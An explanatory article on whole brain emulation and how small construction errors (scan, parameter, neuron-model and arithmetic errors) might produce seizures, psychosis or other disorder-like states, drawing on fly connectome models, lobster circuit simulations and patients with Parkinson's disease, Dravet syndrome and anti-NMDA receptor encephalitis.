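# Psychiatric and neurological consequences of errors in whole brain emulation

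## What is a whole brain emulation, and in what ways could it be slightly wrong?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, built from measurements of that brain's cells and connections, that behaves as the original did because the same things happen inside it. Nobody has made one of a human brain, but fruit fly models have come close enough to the idea that its problems are now practical. Much of the discussion still starts from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The roadmap outlines a plan to scan a brain in detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on a large enough computer.

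An emulation could also be almost right, with only small faults. Small faults in living brains can cause seizures, hallucinations and despair, so a faulty emulation might have something like an illness, and it might suffer if it has experiences. No human emulation exists to examine, so the evidence has to come from simulations, from models of small animals, and from neurological and psychiatric patients. Any conclusion about emulations drawn from patients rests on analogy.

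A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

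The distinction between simulation and emulation also matters for illness. A simulation of a depressed person can produce depressed sentences without any internal process resembling depression. In an emulation, a symptom would have roughly the same kind of cause as in the brain, which is why it is worth trying to compare emulations with patients.

### From tissue to running model

A neuron keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage climbs past a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs down its output fibre, the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, where the spike releases a chemical (a neurotransmitter) that shifts the next cell's voltage slightly towards its threshold if the synapse is excitatory, or away from it if the synapse is inhibitory. The synaptic weight is the number that sets how strongly one neuron's spike affects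 another neuron. A fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, while a human has about 86 billion neurons.

To build a model, researchers ideally start by recording as much neural activity as they can in the living animal. After the animal dies, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron from section to section. People then correct the tracing by hand, which is slow. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) puts the proofreading for the first complete fly map at 33 person-years. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It can be written as a very large table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if neuron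 *j* is inhibitory.

To turn a connectome into a running emulation, somebody has to choose equations for the neurons, fill in the numbers those equations need, and attach the model to a robotic or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. The connectome contains few of those numbers. Mineault lists the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell among the missing information. Recordings from the same animal could supply some of this, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no species in which anyone has recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron. The best coverage is about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*.

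Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, has complained about this gap. In MIRI's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he objected that the Oxford document dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and did not explicitly address how to work out what the parts of an unknown system do. He would not call it a roadmap for that reason.

Nobody knows how much detail the equations need. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from only high-level information processing, as in classic AI, at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites. In an informal poll, participants at the workshop settled around levels 4 to 6, which they thought would need a scan with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

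The choice rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that below some level, finer detail stops mattering, much as one can copy a computer's logic without tracking the currents in its wires. If brains have no such level, emulation will fail. If they do have one but the builders choose a higher level and leave out detail that matters, the model could run and behave plausibly but still be wrong in some unintended way.

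### The fly brain as a worked case

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built about the simplest model that still uses a real brain's wiring. They took the FlyWire connectome of an adult female fly and gave all 127,400 proofread neurons the same rule, leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks the total away over time, and fires if its voltage reaches threshold. In symbols:

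$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}}$$

$$\frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

$$g_i \leftarrow g_i + w_{ji} \quad \text{when neuron } j \text{ fires}$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron *i*, and $g_i$ is the input still acting on it. The top equation pulls the voltage towards its resting value plus $g_i$, and $T_{\text{mbr}}$ fixes how quickly. The middle one makes the input fade. The last line adds a jump of size $w_{ji}$ each time a connected neuron fires. After its own spike, neuron *i* goes back to the reset voltage and stays there briefly. Every neuron has the same constants:

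| Constant | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Resting and reset voltage | −52 mV | where the voltage settles without input, and where it returns after a spike |
| Threshold | −45 mV | where the neuron fires |
| Membrane time constant, $T_{\text{mbr}}$ | 20 ms | how slowly the voltage responds and leaks (10 kΩ cm² × 2 µF/cm²) |
| Synaptic decay time, $\tau$ | 5 ms | how long an input lasts |
| Refractory period | 2.2 ms | pause after a spike |
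| Transmission delay | 1.8 ms | time from a spike to its effect on the next cell |
| Weight per synapse | 0.275 mV | the only fitted value |

All the values except the last come from earlier fly models and recordings. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, times +1 or −1, times 0.275 mV. Shiu and colleagues chose 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), to roughly 80% of its maximal rate. The input fades well before the membrane voltage can fully respond, so by these equations one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 mV at the peak. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same instant to raise a resting neuron's voltage by the 7 mV needed to reach threshold, though fewer are enough if spikes keep arriving.

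The model predicts well for something this crude. Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of its predictions against real flies, and 91% held. The figure falls to 84% without a large screen in which most cell types had no effect on MN9. Most of the model's accuracy comes from the wiring. Sugar input activated MN9 in every run with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs with randomly shuffled weights.

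The same paper reports how changes to the model's parameters affected its accuracy. Lowering the fitted weight by 30% reduced accuracy from 91% to 85%, and raising it by 30% reduced accuracy to 88%. Changing the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by 50%, in either direction, reduced accuracy by two or three percentage points. These results are partly reassuring, but the researchers adjusted the sensory input to compensate for the altered weight, which a builder could do only after noticing that something was wrong. They also changed every weight together, which preserved the relative strengths of the pathways, whereas scattered errors would alter them. Even with this uniform change, water-sensing neurons became significantly worse at activating MN9 at the lower weight, an effect that the average accuracy does not show.

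An error about whether connections excite or inhibit did more specific damage. Glutamate excites some fly neurons and inhibits others, and nobody can yet say which it does at every connection in the brain, so the model treats it as inhibitory throughout. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, many of the model's predictions still held, but bitter taste no longer suppressed the feeding response, and false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. A neurologist might call this a selective deficit, in which one function is lost and much else seems normal, though this is only an analogy because the model has no appetite.

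The model does not account for the neurons' shapes, the different dynamics of their receptors, gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons, which are not visible in this scan), neurons that signal without spiking, or internal states such as hunger. It also leaves out neuropeptides and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. Its weights never change, so activity has no lasting effect on the model.

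Neurons in the model also never fire without input. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so pathways that activate neurons by lifting inhibition cannot work. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this is why the model misses Phantom, a cell type that triggers feeding movements in real flies. The model also misses Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

### What exists in late 2026

Whether the fly model counts as an emulation depends on the criteria used. The website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a minimum set. A model must include approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, represent a diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons (neurons without spatial extent), and operate at the timescale of spiking. The fly model by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the report, clearly meets the requirements on point neurons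 and timescale. It represents little diversity of cell types, because its neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Its 127,400 neurons are about 91% of the fly's total, which meets the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" in the report's full text but not the 95% threshold on the website. Zanichelli and colleagues add that meeting the minimum does not make an emulation accurate. Accuracy depends on fidelity, which is how closely an emulation matches the original brain and person on stated measures.

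More recent fly work includes Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, a continuous map of a single male's brain and nerve cord, which carries commands to the body. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running that map's 166,700 neurons on one chip. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies the equations and constants of Shiu and colleagues, without retuning, to 172,433 neurons from a female fly. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, showed a replica of a fly brain walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the replica cannot form memories.

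Mineault concludes from the year's demonstrations that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of those whose code he could find lack the full loop from sensation to movement, and in several a trained controller produces the behaviour that viewers credit to the connectome. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill, Bingni Brunton and two other colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd example. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained a network to translate between them, and the result walked like a fly. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inside of a model is right, which makes it hard to certify an emulation by watching it.

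Emulating a mammal is much further off. The largest dense map of mouse brain in the 2025 report covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The whole mouse brain is more than 400 cubic millimetres. The human equivalent covers a similar volume of temporal cortex, in which people had fully proofread 104 neurons. Models of a whole human cortical hemisphere exist, but their long-range connections come from diffusion imaging, which cannot resolve synapses. Simulating ten seconds of activity in one of them takes around 200 core-hours, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026). The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

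### Where errors get in

A construction error is a difference from the original brain that scanning, modelling, parameter setting or computation introduces. It can enter at five points.

The scan can be wrong because tracing software may cut one neuron in two, join two into one, or miss synapses. In the female brain-and-cord map, Kenyon cells, neurons that flies use to learn about smells, have an average of 36.6 outgoing links each, compared with about 200 in an earlier scan. The modellers did not correct for this. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if synapses hold memories, missing some could appear as retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Scan errors can also obscure what makes an individual distinct. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass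 connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading can differ about as much as two flies do. An emulation of a particular person would need a scan whose errors are smaller than the differences between that person and other people.

The neuron model can be wrong even where the map is right. Real neurons have branches that process signals locally, and detailed models capture this by dividing each cell into compartments, sometimes thousands of them. Merging compartments reduces the computation needed, but Linssen and Koene note that the error grows gradually as compartments are merged, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough.

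The parameters of an emulation can also be wrong. Shiu and colleagues fitted one global weight for 50 million synapses to a single behaviour, proboscis extension. Fitting a model this way can hide other errors. If a scan missed many synapses, and more in some circuits than in others, a modeller could turn up the global weight until the proboscis extended. The model would then pass the test used to tune it and have the right average strength, but some circuits would be too weak and others too strong, perhaps strong enough to cause runaway firing.

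Missing biology is a separate problem, because tuning cannot properly restore it. A model without dopamine signalling has no dopamine settings to adjust, so its builders can only compensate by distorting something else.

The last possible source of error is the arithmetic. A computer advances the model in fixed intervals of simulated time, called time steps, and stores each quantity with a limited number of bits. Linssen and Koene note that halving the time step typically doubles the computation, and that some models can work with 8 bits or fewer per value instead of the usual 64. There are so many synapses that small savings on each add up to a great deal of money, which creates commercial pressure to use coarser arithmetic.

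An emulation does not have to match its original spike for spike. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the activity of two excellent copies of a brain would soon diverge. They suggest that if a model's errors stay below the brain's own noise, its behavior is practically indistinguishable from one course the original might have taken. That seems reasonable, but a constant error, such as a synaptic weight that is 5% too high, does not average out over time as noise tends to.

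### Disorders that come with the brain

An emulation could also be ill without any construction error. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), a philosopher and a psychiatrist, argue that an emulation would at least be capable of mental disorder, meaning a clinically significant disturbance of cognition, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects some underlying dysfunction. They reason that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and that a whole brain emulation, by definition, replicates all the functions of the brain it copies. They conclude that the emulation has the same propensity. They restrict the claim to the upper rungs of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder of success, where an emulation reproduces at least the activity characteristic of one individual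 brain.

The argument is valid and close to true by definition, because an emulation that copies everything a brain does also copies the ways a brain can fail. It establishes only that a perfect copy would have the capacity for a brain's disorders, not how often or under what conditions they would appear. An imperfect copy might lose the capacity for a disorder along with the function that the disorder affects. For example, the fly model could hardly have a disorder of dopamine signalling, since it treats dopamine neurons as ordinary excitatory ones.

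Krzanowski and Krzanowski also identify flaws in the emulation as a source of illness, since all artefacts have flaws and some of these might look like mental disorders. They mention this in one paragraph and do not pursue it. The argument about perfect copies does not cover such flaws, which are likely to be the more pressing problem for the first emulations because early copies will be the least accurate.

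It could be hard to tell whether a disorder came from the original brain or from an error in the emulation. In survey figures that Krzanowski and Krzanowski cite, 21% of US adults experienced mental illness in 2020, so many emulations would inherit an illness or a liability to one. A symptom missing from the person's medical history suggests an error in the construction, but doesn't prove it. People can carry a liability for decades without falling ill, and slightly weak inhibition or the lack of a body might trigger the illness. The clearest test would be to correct the suspected error and run the emulation again from the same scan. If the symptom disappears, the error was at least part of the cause. If it stays, it came either from the original brain or from an error that nobody has found yet.

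## How small an error is enough to cause symptoms?

Nobody could remove every construction error from an emulation, so it matters which errors are large enough to make it ill. The threshold for a human brain is unknown. In simulations of small animal circuits, some quantities can vary a hundredfold without much effect, but errors of 2% make one circuit fail. Evidence also comes from patients in whom a single component is faulty throughout the brain.

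### Evidence for tolerance

Much of the case that neural circuits tolerate small errors comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the lobster's stomach muscles. It produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell, and tried five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

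About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. Only 2.2% of the total, or 452,516 circuits, also fell within the range recorded from 99 real lobsters on 15 measures of timing. These circuits had little else in common. They included every combination of neuron versions, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, though the seventh was weak in nearly every case.

Neuroscientists call it parameter degeneracy when many different sets of parameters give nearly the same behaviour. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes this in a simpler model of the same rhythm. Among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters each varied over more than 94% of their allowed range.

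Real circuits may not vary as freely as simulated ones. *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, critically examined the inference from simulated circuits to real ones in light of the group's own experiments. Individual components do vary, however. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) measured three potassium conductances (how easily current passes through a set of ion channels) in the same identifiable crab neuron from 22 preparations. Each conductance varied about three- to fourfold, although this neuron has a characteristic firing pattern.

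Degeneracy offers only limited reassurance about emulation. Almost 98% of the lobster circuits failed, so choosing parameters at random would nearly always produce a bad circuit. Although many combinations work, a working combination may fail if a few of its values change. Prinz and colleagues infer that the output depends on how the values are correlated, with an unusual value in one place making up for an unusual value elsewhere. If a builder copied some of a brain's values and guessed the rest, the emulation would lose these pairings.

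Degeneracy also makes errors harder to find. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, circuits that seem identical can differ internally in ways that only a disturbance reveals. If builders tuned an emulation to match the original brain's resting activity, a wrong parameter might become noticeable only under unusual conditions, perhaps the simulated equivalent of a fever or a sleepless night.

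Parkinson's disease is evidence that the human brain can tolerate some damage without symptoms. The disease kills neurons that supply dopamine to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to control movement, and the losses build up before any tremor or slowness appears. Autopsy studies suggested that symptoms start when 50 to 80% of this supply has gone. *Striatal Dopamine Loss in Early Parkinson's Disease* (Heng, Malek and colleagues, 2023) gave a lower figure, using scans of living patients. It reviewed 27 earlier studies, analysed scans of another 413 patients, and put the loss at 35 to 45% within a year of diagnosis. In patients who had symptoms on only one side of the body and were scanned within a year of diagnosis, the half of the striatum serving the side without symptoms had already lost about 34%.

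Estimates from counting cells after death are similar or lower. Heng, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Predominance of Ferroptotic Cell Death Mechanisms in Substantia Nigra Neurodegeneration*, extrapolated back to a loss of about 40% at diagnosis. That figure is uncertain, because cell loss among their 23 patients was not significantly related to how long they had been ill. *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* cites counts that put the loss closer to 30% when movement problems begin. By any of these estimates, a person can lose a large share of an important group of cells and still move normally, at least if the loss is slow.

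### Evidence for fragility

A model neuron can fire in the wrong pattern if its builder has no measurements from the original neuron and uses the average for neurons of its type. Golowasch and colleagues made 2,000 model neurons by choosing five conductances at random, and found 164 that fired in slow bursts of exactly one spike. They treated these as recordings of the same neuron in 164 different animals and averaged the conductances. A new model built from the averages fired three spikes per burst.

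| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Delayed-rectifier potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Built from the average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the membrane after the first. The one-spike neurons lacked enough of at least one current. Some had high sodium conductance and low potassium conductance, and others had the reverse, so their average had enough of both. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L shape, and their average lies outside it. Most of the area around the average is also outside the L, so when the researchers drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike.

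In the same study, averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes per burst. But a builder could not tell which averaged models would fail by checking parameters one at a time, because every value in the failed model was plausible on its own. Seeing the L shape requires measuring both conductances in the same cell.

How much damage an error does also depends on the type of parameter. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models of the lobster circuit that all had a normal rhythm, then added random errors of increasing size to each. In every model, errors in the neurons' own ion channels did more damage than errors in the synapses. The comparison was a little uneven because the circuit has 27 ion-channel conductances and only seven synaptic ones, so the ion-channel errors changed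 far more values at once. A fairer test, in two of the models, varied only two conductances at a time. The rhythm survived over 49 to 61% of the tested range for pairs of ion-channel conductances, and 62 to 94% for pairs of synaptic conductances.

This matters for emulation because a connectome records synapses but not ion channels. If other brains resemble this circuit, a connectome would leave out the parameters that matter most. But other brains may differ, because all the synapses in the lobster model are inhibitory. Fournier and colleagues accept that synapses could matter more in mainly excitatory circuits, and they call for a similar study of the cortex or hippocampus.

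The fly's compass is even more delicate. It is a ring of neurons in which a single patch of activity marks the direction the fly is facing. The patch has to be equally stable at every point on the ring. If some weights are slightly too strong, it can drift towards them, spread or die out. In *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*, Chang, Huang and Lo (2023) modelled the ring with each of two types of inhibitory neuron separately. When they added independent random errors of just 2% to the weights to and from those neurons, the two models worked in only 34% and 37% of trials. A model with both types coped better, but still failed more than half the time once the errors exceeded 4.25%.

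Real flies function with much more uneven wiring. The average number of synapses between two of the cell types in the compass ranges from 1 to 45, depending on the cells compared, and all of the models failed when Chang and colleagues set the weights in proportion to these numbers. The living circuit presumably evens out its weights in some way that the models don't. The 2% limit is therefore a property of the models, but an emulation that left out the same corrections could be just as fragile. The fly feeding model, by contrast, still made mostly correct predictions after a 30% change to all its weights, so no single percentage can serve as a safe limit for a whole brain.

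### Independent and shared errors

The size of the individual errors is often less important than whether they point in the same direction. Suppose a neuron receives input from *N* equally strong and equally active excitatory synapses, and each weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. Some weights will be too high and others too low, so most of the error cancels when the neuron adds its inputs together. The typical error in the sum is

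$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

If a neuron sums 10,000 synapses of equal weight and each weight has an independent random error of about 20%, the errors mostly cancel, and the sum is typically off by 20% divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.2%. If every weight is instead 2% too high, the errors don't cancel and the sum is 2% too high, ten times the error in the first case even though each weight is off by only a tenth as much.

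The effect on the neuron can be greater still, because what drives it is roughly the difference between excitation and inhibition, and in many brain circuits these nearly cancel. Suppose that excitation is 100 in arbitrary units and inhibition is 95:

| Error | Excitation | Inhibition | Net input | Change in net input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 5 | |
| Independent 20% errors in 10,000 excitatory synapses (typical result, upwards) | 100.2 | 95 | 5.2 | +4% |
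| Shared 2% error in excitation only | 102 | 95 | 7 | +40% |
| Shared 2% error in both excitation and inhibition | 102 | 96.9 | 5.1 | +2% |

A shared error is therefore most dangerous when it affects one side of the balance.

Errors do not have to be identical to cause this problem. If the errors in any two synapses have a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the sum becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

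If each of 10,000 synapses has a 20% error, a correlation of only 0.01 between those errors gives an overall error of about 2%, the same size as the shared error in the example. Adding synapses would hardly reduce it, because the part caused by the correlation does not shrink as *N* grows. A correlation this weak would be easy to miss when checking synapses a few at a time.

Errors in an emulation could be correlated for many reasons. Tracing software might miss faint synapses throughout a badly stained region, or a modeller might use a slightly wrong constant for every cell of a given type. Without some estimate of how strongly the errors are correlated, knowing that the average synapse is accurate to within 20% would help little in judging safety.

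Independent errors can also cause harm. If 100 strong synapses supply nearly all of a neuron's input, the same 20% errors give a typical error of 2% in the total input, even if the neuron also has thousands of weak synapses. Averaging gives the fly compass little protection because the compass has few neurons and depends on fine differences between positions on the ring. Memories could be vulnerable for a similar reason if the brain stores them in the relative strengths of particular synapses, since scattered errors could damage that pattern while barely changing the total input.

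### Two diseases of a single component

Some diseases resemble shared errors because they alter the same component in many cells. One is Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in infancy. Most patients have a fault in one of their two copies of *SCN1A*, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.1. In many patients, the faulty copy produces no working channels, which leaves roughly half the normal amount.

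These children have seizures because they have too little Nav1.1, a sodium channel that many inhibitory neurons depend on more heavily than excitatory neurons do. Neurons need sodium channels to fire, and although the gene is faulty in every cell, the fault weakens inhibition most. Seizures usually start in the first year of life, often during a fever, and the child's development later slows. Drugs that block sodium channels help in many other epilepsies but tend to make this one worse. Other variants of the gene cause milder epilepsy, and some people who carry them never have a seizure.

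By analogy, a modeller who set one channel's conductance too low in every neuron might upset the balance between excitation and inhibition, even though the error was the same in every cell. Dravet syndrome is evidence that a fault in one component can cause severe illness. But halving the supply of a channel is a large error, so we can't infer from the syndrome whether a 2% error would also cause severe illness.

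Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is a closer parallel in one respect, because it can affect adults whose brains developed normally. The NMDA receptor responds to the neurotransmitter glutamate, carries excitatory signals and helps synapses change in strength. In this disease, the immune system makes antibodies against the receptor, and neurons respond by withdrawing receptors from their surfaces. Ketamine, a drug that blocks the same receptor, can also alter perception.

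*Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis in a Patient with Previous Psychosis and Neurological Abnormalities* sets out the usual sequence. It often begins like an ordinary infection. Psychiatric and cognitive symptoms follow, typically within two weeks, and then seizures. Days to weeks later the patient becomes less responsive, sometimes alternating between agitation and catatonia, a state in which people may stop moving or speaking. Involuntary movements appear, especially of the face and mouth. Control of heart rate, blood pressure and temperature becomes unstable, and breathing may fail. The frequencies below come from a series of 100 patients that Dalmau and colleagues published in 2008, as tabulated in *Two Cases of Anti-NMDA Receptor Encephalitis*:

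| Feature, in the usual order | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Symptoms like those of an infection | 86% (of 84 patients with this information) |
| Psychiatric symptoms | 77% |
| Seizures | 76% |
| Abnormal movements | 86% |
| Breathing failure or need for a breathing tube | 66% |

The figures differ a good deal between series. For example, the share of patients with breathing problems ranges from 23% to 83% across the seven series in the same table. The order of symptoms also varies. *Anti-N-Methyl-D-Aspartate Receptor Encephalitis* describes a study of 230 cases in which the timing of psychiatric symptoms differed greatly from person to person.

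*The psychopathology of NMDAR-antibody encephalitis in adults* (Al-Diwani, Handel and colleagues, 2019) reviewed published reports of 1,100 adults with the disease. Of these, 95% had psychiatric symptoms, including 5% who had no other symptoms. Among the 464 whose psychiatric symptoms were described in enough detail to classify, 68% had disturbed behaviour, 67% psychosis, 47% mood symptoms, 30% catatonia and 21% disturbed sleep. Most patients had several of these, and a mixture of mood disorder and psychosis described them better than any single diagnosis. Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so the true proportions may differ.

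A fault in one kind of receptor can therefore produce a wide range of symptoms, with no obvious sign of which component is to blame. Standard brain imaging often does not help: among the patients with results, MRI was abnormal in only 32%, while recordings of the brain's electrical activity were abnormal in 62%. Purely psychiatric episodes seem to be more common in relapses. *Autoantibodies to central nervous system neuronal surface antigens* cites a study by Kayser and colleagues in which such episodes made up 4% of cases overall but 28% among patients who relapsed. This is only an analogy for emulations, but a copy with a receptor error might first seem psychotic or depressed and have seizures later, or never.

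Even this disease is an imperfect parallel. Patients lose different numbers of receptors, so we cannot tell from their symptoms the smallest loss that would cause illness. They also have an active immune disease and often a fever, both of which may contribute to some of the symptoms.

### Why patients are an imperfect guide

A patient's brain has usually had time to adapt to its fault. In Parkinson's disease, as Heng, Malek and colleagues explain, the striatum reduces the number of transporters that clear dopamine from the synapse, and surviving neurons produce more dopamine. Both changes help maintain the signal as cells die. In Dravet syndrome, the brain develops with the faulty channel. An emulation would have its construction errors as soon as it started running, without having had time to adapt. If its neurons also lacked homeostatic plasticity, the process by which living neurons regulate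 their own activity, it could not adjust later either. An error that a patient could tolerate might therefore cause symptoms in an emulation.

The comparison with patients can also overstate the harm to an emulation. Some of a patient's disability may come from years of seizures or from abnormal development, and an emulation of a healthy adult would not start with that damage. An emulation could also be repaired much faster. *An update on anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis* (Dalmau, Armangue and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 80% of patients improve with treatment, but slowly. Engineers could correct an emulation's receptor setting at once, although anything the faulty copy had learned in the meantime would remain unless they restored an earlier saved state.

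An emulation that accurately copies a fault in the brain could still develop symptoms if its builders missed how the brain had adapted to that fault. For example, a person might have lost a quarter of the dopamine neurons involved in movement but have no symptoms because the remaining ones work harder. If a scan counted the surviving neurons correctly but the modellers gave each one the average output of a cell in a healthy brain, the emulation would have too little dopamine and might develop movement problems that the person never had. Its builders could easily mistake these problems for a disorder carried over from the person, since the original brain was missing the same neurons.

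## Why might a miscalibrated emulation have seizures?

A seizure is a spell of excessive or synchronised firing in many neurons, and it temporarily changes what a person does, feels or perceives. Emulations could be prone to something similar because neurons excite one another in loops. If excitation is slightly too strong, each pass around a loop increases the error.

### How one spike leads to others

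The branching ratio, *m*, is the average number of further spikes that one spike causes directly. Each of those spikes causes *m* more, so the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first spike, is

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m} \qquad (m < 1)$$

Suppose that *m* is 0.95 in a healthy brain, and that an error in the strength of every excitatory synapse changes *m* in proportion:

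| Error in synaptic strength | *m* | Average spikes per cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% too weak | 0.76 | 4 |
| None | 0.95 | 20 |
| 3% too strong | 0.9785 | 47 |
| 5% too strong | 0.9975 | 400 |
| 6% too strong | 1.007 | no limit |

At 6%, each generation of spikes is on average larger than the one before, and activity grows until something limits it. In the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, for instance, the 2.2 ms pause after each spike would cap a neuron at about 450 spikes a second. If the number of further spikes each spike triggers follows a Poisson distribution, only about one spike in 70 would start a cascade that keeps growing. But a whole brain fires so often that such a cascade would soon start.

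*Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* gives a network's expected activity at the next moment as *m* times its present activity plus *h*, the drive from outside the network. Activity is steady at *h*/(1 − *m*), so the 3% error also more than doubles the network's steady firing rate for the same input.

Living brains seem to work close to the point of runaway activity, which is reached when *m*, the average number of spikes that each spike triggers, equals 1. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* reports estimates of *m* from 0.963 to 0.998 in the cortex of monkeys and cats and the hippocampus of rats. The median was 0.984, which corresponds to about 63 spikes per cascade by the simple formula 1/(1 − *m*). By that formula, synapses only about 1.6% stronger would bring a brain at the median to the point of runaway activity. Real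 brains presumably tolerate a larger increase, because the formula leaves out stabilizing mechanisms such as inhibition that increases with activity.

Builders could lower the risk of seizures by turning excitation well down, but the emulation would probably process information less well. Wilting and Priesemann (2015) point out in *Quantifying the distance to criticality under subsampling* that models process information best near *m* = 1, where runaway activity also becomes a danger.

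Finding the right value of *m* for a particular person would also be hard. Engineers can count every spike in an emulation but can record only a small sample of neurons in the original brain, and the usual method of estimating *m* from a small sample gives values that are far too low. *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular* demonstrates this with a simulated network whose true value was 0.98. The usual method estimated 0.21 from 50 neurons and 0.002 from a single neuron, while a newer method recovered the correct value. An emulation tuned to 0.21 instead of 0.98 would be far too quiet.

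### Calcium and synchrony in a model of rat cortex

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in detail, published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. One of its settings is the concentration of calcium in the fluid around the neurons. Raising it makes a spike more likely to release neurotransmitter at a synapse. The effect is larger at many excitatory synapses than at inhibitory ones, so more calcium shifts the balance towards excitation.

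At a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar (mM), which experimenters typically use for slices of living tissue, the model fired in synchronous bursts about once a second. At 1 mM, close to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The transition between the two patterns was abrupt. At calcium levels above the transition, inhibition acted too slowly to contain a burst, and activity spread through the circuit at increasing speed. The project's researchers then recorded from real slices at high and low calcium and saw the same difference.

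The safe margin for calcium is narrow. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues ran the model at 1.25 mM, where it best reproduces activity in living animals, and described that state as just below the critical point. The Blue Brain Project had also built five versions of the circuit, each using data from a different rat, and their transitions fell between 1.23 and 1.31 mM. A single setting of 1.25 mM would therefore put at least one of the five above its transition. If human brains vary in a similar way, builders would have to calibrate each emulation separately. *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* describes a 2026 model of the same region in which researchers still make this adjustment by hand, setting calcium and potassium to whatever values produce lifelike activity.

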